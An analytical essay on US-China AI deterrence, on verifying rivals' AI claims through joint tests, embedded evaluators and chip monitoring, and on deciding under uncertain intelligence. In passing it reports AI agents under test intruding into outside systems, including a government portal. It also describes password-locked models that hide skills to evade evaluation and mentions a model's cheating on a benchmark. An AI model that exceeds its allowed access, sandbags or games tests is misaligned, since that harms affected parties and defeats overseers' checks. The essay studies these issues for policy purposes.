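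Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, repeating the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make that impulse less destabilising. *Against racing to AGI* partly concedes the point, because it accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

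This reply is good if states would turn to sabotage even without MAIM. But that premise is a forecast, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the original argument as a forecast too. If governments are less inclined to attack AI projects than Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, an official doctrine of sabotage could encourage attacks that would not otherwise happen.

Other proposals are meant to reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, partly by preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Such preparations reduce L in the condition above. If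 they cut it from 100 to 50, the probability needed to justify an attack rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and a finding that wrongly raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 no longer changes the decision. Resilience therefore protects against wrong findings even when nobody can tell which ones are wrong, though it may be impossible to prepare adequately for a rival with superintelligence.

### When an accident looks like an attack

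A government could also react to an AI system's behaviour without knowing it was accidental. In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside computer systems, including an Australian government portal. The operators of such a portal would see an intruder looking for weaknesses or trying to get past a login page. They could not tell from those actions alone whether a foreign government had ordered the intrusion.

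Tracing the intruder to a developer's servers wouldn't show whether a government was behind the intrusion, because a government could rent the same servers or use the company as cover. Australia and the United States are allies, so Australian officials would have little reason to suspect an American attack. Chinese officials who found an American company's agent in a ministry's network would have much more reason to suspect one, particularly during a military crisis.

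An American denial might not reassure Beijing, since Washington would also deny a real operation. The company could offer its test records, but Beijing might suspect that someone had edited them, and the company might not want to reveal how its model worked. The company might also need days to find out what its agents had done. A direct channel for reporting incidents would at least let officials begin explaining sooner.

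If such accidents become more common, an intrusion will be weaker evidence of a deliberate attack. But a government that wanted to sabotage a rival could then claim that its attack was a test that had gone wrong.

MAIM would make these misunderstandings more dangerous. A state that expected sabotage to begin with a covert cyberattack might mistake a wandering agent for one, especially if the agent entered an AI laboratory. It might also blame a rival when faulty equipment made a training run fail. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves discuss how hard it can be to attribute attacks, a serious problem for a strategy that depends on each side understanding what the other is doing.

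Officials who read an evaluation that found a Chinese model to be good at hacking may be quicker to suspect China of the next unexplained intrusion. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so knowing which model was used in an attack doesn't show who carried it out. For example, a DeepSeek model was reportedly used in the attack on South Korean financial institutions, but that alone is not evidence that Beijing was involved.

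## Checking a finding with the rival's cooperation

A laboratory that denies having a secret model will be more convincing if it lets outsiders inspect its systems. *Verification* means checking a claim about a rival without having to trust the rival. Testers can download and test open weights without permission, but the methods in the table need the rival's help, and each tests a different claim.

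| Method | Claim it can test | How a rival could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests on the same model | How well that model performs | Hand over a weaker version, or train it to do badly |
| Evaluators inside a developer | What the developer has built but not released | Do the sensitive work somewhere else |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips a site holds | Leave a site off the list |
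| Monitoring of chips or training runs | What the chips have been computing | Use unmonitored chips, or disguise the run |

No method in the table can prove on its own that a country has no hidden system anywhere.

### Agreed tests on the same model

CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about V4 partly because they used different tasks and budgets. In a cooperative test, both sides first agree on the tasks, the software around the model, the computing budget and the scoring rule. They can then publish a hash of the test files before anyone runs them, to prove that nobody swapped the tasks after seeing the results. CAISI could have used a hash to prove that it chose its V4 benchmarks in advance.

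Closed models are harder to check because the developer won't share the weights and the tester won't share secret questions. One solution is to run the test on a locked computer that both sides have examined and that releases only a score. This suits question sets better than agent tasks, where a score alone can be badly misleading. The Japanese testers needed to read the logs to discover that their first set-up had failed GLM-5.3.

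A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. If it publishes a hash of the weights it submits, inspectors can later compare that with the system in use. A hash doesn't help if the developer has trained the model to hide a skill, but retraining the model might. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. Retraining on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to bring the hidden skill back without the password. An agreement should therefore let testers retrain the model, though most developers of closed models would resist this.

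So far, joint testing has mostly been done by allies. The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. Ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of evaluation institutes in November 2024. In the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. This is discouraging for rivals, because these testers were friendly and were working on a model that anyone could download. China is not a member of the network and set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025.

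In 2025 two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. The tests mostly measured how the models tend to behave, not what they can do. But the exercise shows that competitors can test each other's models without handing over weights, and American and Chinese institutes could do the same with released models.

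### Evaluators inside a developer

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period and can see unreleased models, training records and staff. This is the most direct way to check a claim about the company's strongest system, and tests of released models can't check such a claim. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

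Both pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on details such as who picks the evaluators, which computers they can use and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes. An evaluator who sees only what managers choose to show can learn little more than one outside the company. A company could also move a sensitive project to a subsidiary or a government site that the pledges don't cover.

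An American nonprofit inside Anthropic might reassure the American public, but Chinese officials would have a further reason for doubt, since they would have to trust the nonprofit as well as the company. An evaluator from a country that both governments trust, perhaps Singapore, would help more. It could also protect the company's secrets by reporting only an agreed statement, such as that no model on the premises scores above a certain level on a certain test. China would have to accept similar evaluations in its own laboratories, and the pledges of two American companies do nothing to bring that about.

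### Data centres and chips

Inspectors who walk through a data centre can count the chips and identify their type. That would settle disputes like the one over DeepSeek's H100s, but only for the buildings they visit. They can't tell by looking what the chips are computing.

How much a clean inspection should reassure depends on how many of the possible sites it covers. Take the earlier example in which a single source's report put the probability of a secret Chinese model at 30%. If inspectors would have found such a model 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to

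(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 11%.

If the searchers could reach only half of the places where the model might be, they would have a 35% chance of finding it if it were there. Finding nothing would therefore lower the probability that it is there only to about 22%.

Small sites are the main difficulty. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips. With their servers and cooling, these would draw roughly 3 megawatts, probably too little to stand out in a satellite photograph. Inspectors could instead try to account for every chip in the country, but even a small error in the total could hide a lot of work. If a country had a million such chips (an invented number) and inspectors couldn't trace 3% of them, the missing 30,000 could in principle repeat V3's training, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in under four days.

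Monitoring goes further and checks what the chips have done. Shavit (2023) proposes a scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a model from DeepMind:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each large training run, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and check that the recorded hashes match a declared run.
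4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the declared data and settings really lead from one saved copy to the next.
5. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can collect a large number of chips outside the scheme.

The third step is surprisingly cheap. If a fraction f of the chips worked on a secret run and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of picking at least one of them is

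1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 2,048 secret chips among a million, inspectors who check about 1,460 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the formula works only for chips on the inspectors' list, so they would never sample the 30,000 missing ones. The fifth step is therefore the hard one, particularly in a country that makes its own chips and already owns many without the monitoring feature.

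A developer could also tamper with the recording software, or split a training run into pieces that look like ordinary use by customers. The scheme is designed to catch large runs, but much of the recent progress has come from smaller ones, such as those that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers six approaches to verification that could back each other up. One builds security features into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three depend on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. Employees may know about a site that isn't on any list. According to the report, governments could eventually verify rules on large AI projects by combining these approaches, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. An official who receives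 an alarming finding this year therefore can't use that technology to check it.

The rival may also distrust the monitoring device. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, after American politicians had called for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors. Chinese regulators may see no difference between a chip that reports to an inspector and one that lets Washington spy on them.

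### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of problem explains most failures to limit weapons. Two countries would usually both save money by agreeing to arm less, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is complying. The same access may reveal where those forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency can show compliance and still be safe, and often no such level exists.

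They find this trade-off in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, in the rivalry between the superpowers after it, and in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that UN inspectors were also helping the Americans choose targets. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries. The cases are less convincing as proof that the trade-off was the main obstacle each time, because governments that distrust inspectors usually have other reasons to keep arming.

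Inspection can change whether a government meets the earlier condition for a preventive attack, p · q · L > C. In the earlier example, a government that put p, the chance that its rival was about to gain a decisive capability, at 0.5 would attack, because the product was 25 and the cost only 20. If a visit by inspectors to the rival's data centre then lowers the government's estimate of p to 0.3, the product falls to 15 and the attack no longer seems worthwhile.

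But the inspectors also saw the power lines and the cooling system. If this raises q, the chance that an attack would stop the project, from 0.5 to 0.8, the product is 24, and the government still attacks. The inspection now has to lower p below 0.25 to prevent the attack. A rival that foresees this may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide, and the government may take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

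Inspecting AI laboratories carries another risk that matters less in missile inspections. An inspector who learns how a laboratory trained its model could help laboratories at home catch up, and one who could copy the weights would have the model itself. If American officials are right that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used restricted chips, an honest count of its chips would also give Washington evidence for sanctions.

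### How New START limited what inspectors saw

The United States and Russia managed the trade-off for some years under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles and bombers and reported when they moved. Each missile had its own identification number. Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year.

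Inspectors needed to know how many warheads a missile carried, but not how the warheads worked. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

The inspectors chose which missile to check, so the hosts risked exposure if they cheated on any of them. If 10% of the missiles carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, by the same formula as for the chips, and twenty would have an 88% chance. Each side could therefore learn a lot about the whole force by inspecting a small part of it. Satellites also let each side count silos and submarines, and made it hard to hide a large undeclared force.

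The two countries carried out 328 inspections before stopping in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and scoffed at the idea of letting Americans inspect such places. Washington denied encouraging or enabling strikes inside Russia. Putin had other motives, but his complaint was the one Coe and Vaynman would predict. The treaty expired in February 2026.

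### Why a model is harder to count

A missile is large, must be built in a factory, and takes time to move or copy. But V3's weights, at roughly 700 gigabytes, fit on a portable drive. A laboratory could show inspectors one copy and keep another, so destroying the first would not prove that the laboratory had given up the model. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has enough chips.

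A warhead count is also a fairly definite measure of the damage a force can do. Counting models doesn't measure their capability in the same way, because what a model can do depends on its tools, budget and later training. If a treaty banned models that can complete tasks requiring more than 100 hours of human work, whether the ban covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how METR scored its cheating.

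In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) expect arms control to be hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and when the technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look at a great deal to learn anything, which exposes much about the side being inspected. AI fits this description well, since a model that repairs a bank's software can also attack it.

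Chips are more like missiles in this respect. They are physical, hard to manufacture and possible to number, which is why so many proposals start with them. But a chip count is only a rough guide to how good a country's models are.

### What the United States and China agreed in September

The two governments have not agreed to any of these methods. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two agreements from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026: a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described both but called the technology "super intelligence".

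Trade officials run the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it under the existing trade talks and had already held a first session. Both are senior and they meet often, but they are also bargaining over tariffs, and neither runs a laboratory or a testing institute.

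The channel is for notification. In talks before the summit, the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House fact sheet does not define "incident", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

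In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. Each knew exactly what it had to report and could watch for the other's launches with its own satellites and radars. By contrast, if the AI channel leaves each government to decide what counts as an incident, neither can accuse the other of failing to report one.

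A channel also needs someone to answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". The September summit may help a little, because the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

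### What the Shenzhen meeting added

On 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful even though it wouldn't give either side access to the other's models. For example, if Chinese and American testers agreed on a scoring rule for ExploitBench, they would at least stop arguing over figures that measure different things.

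China's official account of the meeting doesn't mention such an exchange, the incident channel or a new session of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more "communication and coordination" on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but it is for the relationship as a whole.

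The most specific result comes from Bessent alone. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said, more narrowly, in the same interview that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second version would let AI act alone in smaller operations, such as shooting down a drone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so it is hard to know which version, if either, China accepted.

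In 2024, by contrast, a narrower promise did appear in writing. The White House's account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi stated that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Monitoring would be very hard. An inspector could watch an officer press a button in a command centre, but could not tell whether the officer had time to question the machine's advice or whether a software update could remove the button. A commander who approved every recommendation within a second would still satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under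 the pressure of war unless the limits are clear.

The published accounts of the two meetings mention no right for either country to test, inspect or monitor anything in the other. Both governments seem to prefer this for now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips. Analysts think such curbs will test the truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Because Washington is trying to shrink China's chip inventories, Beijing has little reason to let it inspect them.

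The channel could still help with a narrower problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times explainer as Wu, doubts that either government could assure the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. But if an American company found that its agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Washington could report the time, the addresses the agent used and the machines it reached. Chinese officials could compare these with their own records, which they have no reason to distrust.

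The report would be most convincing if it arrived before the ministry had noticed anything, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would rarely reveal it. Even then, the report wouldn't prove that the agent had acted by accident, and a clever attacker might admit a small intrusion to hide a larger one.

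## Choosing a response before the finding is confirmed

Few rivals admit inspectors, so officials and executives often have to respond to a finding that nobody has confirmed. Doing nothing is also a response, and it can be the wrong one. Suppose an intelligence agency tells a minister that a Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model that can break into banks without human help, and may soon use it. The minister can work through five steps:

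1. Restate the claim with its confidence and source. "One informant reports this model, and the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is real" is much more useful than "China can hack our banks".
2. List rival explanations. The informant may have seen a weaker model that experts were guiding, or the laboratory may be exaggerating to attract investors.
3. Name the result that would change the decision, such as a report from a second informant with separate access. If no obtainable result would change it, more checking is a waste of time.
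4. Sort the possible responses by how easily someone could reverse them.
5. Set a review date, and name the person who will do the review.

The third step should come before any new evidence arrives. Otherwise an official who already believes the claim can explain away whatever turns up, as Team B did when it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, already asks analysts for much of this. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to describe the quality and possible bias of their sources and to assess plausible alternative explanations. Where appropriate, they should also identify evidence that would change their judgment. The last two steps are up to the minister.

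Sorting responses by reversibility is harder than it looks, because a government can cancel a measure without cancelling its effects:

| Response | What someone can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring and faster software repairs at banks | Nearly all of it | The money already spent |
| Suspending a foreign model in government offices | The suspension | The cost of switching products |
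| Export controls | The rule | The rival's new domestic industry |
| Public accusation | Little, even with a correction | The headline and the rival's distrust |
| Publishing a competing model's weights | Nothing | Every downloaded copy |
| Sabotage of the laboratory | Nothing | The damage and a motive to retaliate |

### A worked example

Let p be the chance that the threat to the banks is real. In invented units, a real threat costs 100 if nobody prepares for it. Extra monitoring and repairs cost 5 and halve the loss. Sabotaging the laboratory costs 40, mostly because of the likely retaliation, and removes 90% of the loss. The expected costs are:

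- 100p for doing nothing
- 5 + 50p for the defence
- 40 + 10p for sabotage

| p | Do nothing | Defence | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 7.5 | 40.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 43 |
| 60% | 60 | 35 | 46 |
| 90% | 90 | 50 | 49 |

The defence is better than doing nothing when p is above 10%, and sabotage is better than the defence only when p is above 87.5%. A minister can therefore justify the defence on quite weak evidence, but needs very strong evidence to justify sabotage.

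If nobody has thought of the defence, sabotage becomes the best choice once p passes about 44%. A minister whose advisers offer only sabotage or inaction should therefore ask them for a third option before asking for more intelligence. The defence also has to be effective, because if it removed only a fifth of the loss, sabotage would become the better choice at 50%.

Now suppose p is 30% and the agency could run one more check, which detects a real threat 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. By the Bayesian calculation used earlier for informants, an alarm would raise p to about 77%, and no alarm would lower it to about 9%. With the defence available, the minister would use it after an alarm and do nothing otherwise. The threat is real and detected 24% of the time, real and missed 6% of the time, and absent with a false alarm 7% of the time, so the expected cost is

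0.24 × 55 + 0.06 × 100 + 0.07 × 5 = 19.55.

Without the check, the minister would simply use the defence, at an expected cost of 20. The check therefore saves only about 0.5. But if the only choices are inaction and sabotage, the minister would sabotage the laboratory after an alarm, and the expected cost is

0.24 × 50 + 0.06 × 100 + 0.07 × 40 = 20.8.

Without the check, the minister would do nothing, with an expected loss of 30, so the same check now reduces the expected loss by about 9. Checking is worth more here because the wrong choice would lead to a much larger loss. With these numbers, having the defence but no check (an expected loss of 20) is also slightly better than having the check but no defence (20.8).

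### Acting early or waiting

One reason to act early is that AI changes quickly. About two months after its predecessor's release, GLM-5.3 more than doubled that model's score on ExploitBench. A check that takes three months may confirm a finding about a model that its developer has already replaced. Banks that wait for proof may also repair their software only after criminals have downloaded the model's weights, which nobody can take back.

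Past surprises, such as the first Soviet bomb and the nuclear sites Iraq hid before 1991, also support acting early. In the Soviet case, an official who waited for confirmation would not have had it until the bomb was tested in 1949.

Further study would sometimes achieve little. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three things that people call "confidence": how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with further study. They argue that the third matters most when deciding whether to wait.

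One example is the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to look for more evidence. By spring 2011 they had exhausted the feasible methods without identifying the occupants, and their estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there still ranged from 60% to 95%. Every extra week gave the occupants another chance to notice the surveillance and leave. Obama ordered a raid even though the evidence was still circumstantial, because waiting had become riskier and was unlikely to produce better evidence.

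The case for waiting is strongest when a mistaken response could not be undone and the threat is not close. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a nuclear weapons programme. But his agency couldn't find the other parts, such as a plant for extracting plutonium, so he could give the judgment only "with low confidence". Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, and they could keep watching it. Bush decided not to strike. Waiting worked for the United States partly because Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

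Iraq in 2003 is a more serious example, because the inspectors were asking for only months to settle the remaining questions. An attack can also destroy the evidence. If the minister sabotaged the Chinese laboratory, the world might never learn whether its model could break into banks.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a cheap, reversible defence is available, because the minister can act early and keep checking. The hard case is one where the only useful measure is irreversible and the threat may arrive before the check is finished. Suppose p is 60% and the choice is between inaction and sabotage. Immediate sabotage costs 46. Checking first costs 37.6 if the result arrives in time. If a real attack has a chance r of coming before the result, checking first costs

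37.6 + 24r,

which is still less than 46 as long as r is below 35%. Someone who wants to skip the check therefore needs evidence that an attack is imminent, as well as evidence that the model exists. An agency can be right about the model and have no idea when anyone will use it.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

ODNI gives analysts seven terms for likelihood and assigns each a range. The last column of the table applies these ranges to the threat to the banks.

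| Term | Probability | Best response in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Do nothing |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Do nothing below 10%, defence above |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Defence |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Defence |
| Likely | 55–80% | Defence |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Defence below 87.5%, sabotage above |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Sabotage |

Five of the terms lead to a single answer. The minister has to ask for a number when the term is "very unlikely" or "very likely". "Unlikely" also sounds like a reason to do nothing, even though a 30% chance easily justifies the defence.

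Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. People can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They might also put the chance that a secret model exists at 50%, but only because they have no idea. To avoid confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

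That rule has not ended the confusion. The National Intelligence University (NIU), a government college for intelligence officers, finished a paper on the problem in 2019, which was released in 2024. NIU (2024) reports that the directive never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies use "high", "moderate" and "low", but some base them only on sources, while others also count assumptions or the risk of deception. Analysts also seem to choose "moderate" by default, which gives a reader very little information.

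NIU calls it "nonsensical" to judge an invasion almost certain with low confidence. Hayden's briefing on al-Kibar came close to that, yet Bush found it useful. Hayden was sure there was a weapons programme because a hidden reactor made little sense without one, but he had no direct evidence of it. A minister who hears a similar judgement should ask what the certainty is based on.

Officials can use these distinctions if someone spells them out. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were there. They also varied the evidence, the level of disagreement and the prospects for learning more, and each of these affected how the participants judged the decisions.

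The probability estimates may be wrong. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 63,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Most questions concerned existing facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials were 90% sure a statement was true, it was true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of participants would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

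An error of that size could reverse the minister's decision. Sabotage is slightly cheaper than the defence at 90%, but at 57% it costs 45.7 and the defence costs only 33.5.

Friedman suggests treating "likely" claims as closer to 60% than 90%. That would have worsened the Canadian intelligence forecasts described earlier, because those analysts were too cautious. The Canadians were writing reports in their own field, whereas Friedman's participants were answering quick surveys on many subjects. A minister's first reaction to a headline is probably more like a survey answer. An agency's own record is a better guide to its reports than either study.

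Friedman also tested a remedy by telling some participants, before they began, how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent about two minutes reading this and had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for a control group. That is a useful gain for two minutes of reading, but the score is still worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%. He surveyed each person only once, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

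### Whether structured techniques help

Intelligence agencies teach *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

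Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does not count evidence in favour of an explanation, which can produce odd results. Suppose four reports strongly support the claim that the laboratory has the model, and one strongly contradicts it. ACH would favour the rival explanation, a bluff, even if it had almost no support, as long as the only evidence against it was one weak contradiction.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that these techniques had received little systematic evaluation. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) still found little evidence on how analysts apply the techniques or whether they work.

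In one of the few randomised trials of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues, such as the man's language and age. Half had just trained in ACH and used it, while the others worked as they liked. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

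In one small trial, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts recognise which clues were most informative but didn't make their final probabilities more accurate. The analysts were given every possible explanation and all the evidence, so ACH might help more when the difficulty is thinking of the right explanation. An earlier review of the research found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, though critics dispute that conclusion.

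The bias that ACH is meant to correct may also be less common than its supporters assume. When researchers gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets similar puzzles, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each explanation. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Suppose there are only three possibilities, and an adviser gives 50% to a secret model, 40% to a weaker model with human help and 40% to a bluff. These add up to 130%, so subtracting 10 points from each gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The minister can then ask a second adviser, who hasn't seen the first one's answer, to do the same.

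Listing rival explanations is still worthwhile, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of whichever claim they are asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. An agency could use the same method on a claim about a rival's AI by asking half its staff how likely the claim is to be true and the other half how likely it is to be false.

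*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasting methods, such as numerical probabilities and carefully worded questions, to existing analytic techniques. Agencies could then at least score the results and learn which techniques are worth the time.

### Lost caveats, repeated sources and forgotten measures

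The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq dropped a caveat from the secret version. The secret text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and nerve agents, while the public text read "Baghdad has begun renewed production", according to an account of the Senate's findings reposted by Global Policy Forum. The Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the public version also omitted dissenting opinions and, in one case, added threatening language.

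Leaving out "we assess" can change the minister's decision. If the phrase means a 60% chance that the claim is true, the minister should choose the defence. If it is left out and the minister treats the claim as certain, sabotage looks better, scoring 50 against 55 for the defence (lower is better).

Even a report that keeps its caveats may not explain its uncertainty well enough. The secret estimate had many caveats, but *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate committee found the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers. A minister can guard against this by asking that the first paragraph give the probability and the main reason for doubt, and by having the original analyst read the summary before it goes out.

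Circular sourcing happens when one source's claim returns through several channels and looks like confirmation. Curveball's many reports carried a similar risk, because they all depended on one man. In the earlier example of a secret model, counting one repeated report as independent raised the probability from 30% to 77%, and counting a second would raise it to 96%. The minister in the bank example would still choose the defence at 77%, but sabotage would look justified at 96%, although the agency had learned nothing since the first report. To prevent this, the agency has to trace every report to the person or instrument that produced it and count each origin once.

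A temporary measure can also continue after the evidence for it has weakened, as Kennedy's missile build-up continued after the supposed missile gap was disproved. In the bank example, suppose the 5 units pay for three months of defence and later evidence lowers p to 1%. Doing nothing then costs 1 unit and the defence costs 5.5, so each renewal wastes 4.5. After nine renewals, the total waste exceeds the 40 units that sabotage would have cost.

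Banks might not object to the monitoring, since it also catches ordinary thieves, and the official who ordered it has little reason to reconsider it. A review date can pass without anyone noticing, so an expiry date is safer for a defence like this one. The monitoring then stops after three months unless someone presents current evidence for renewing it.
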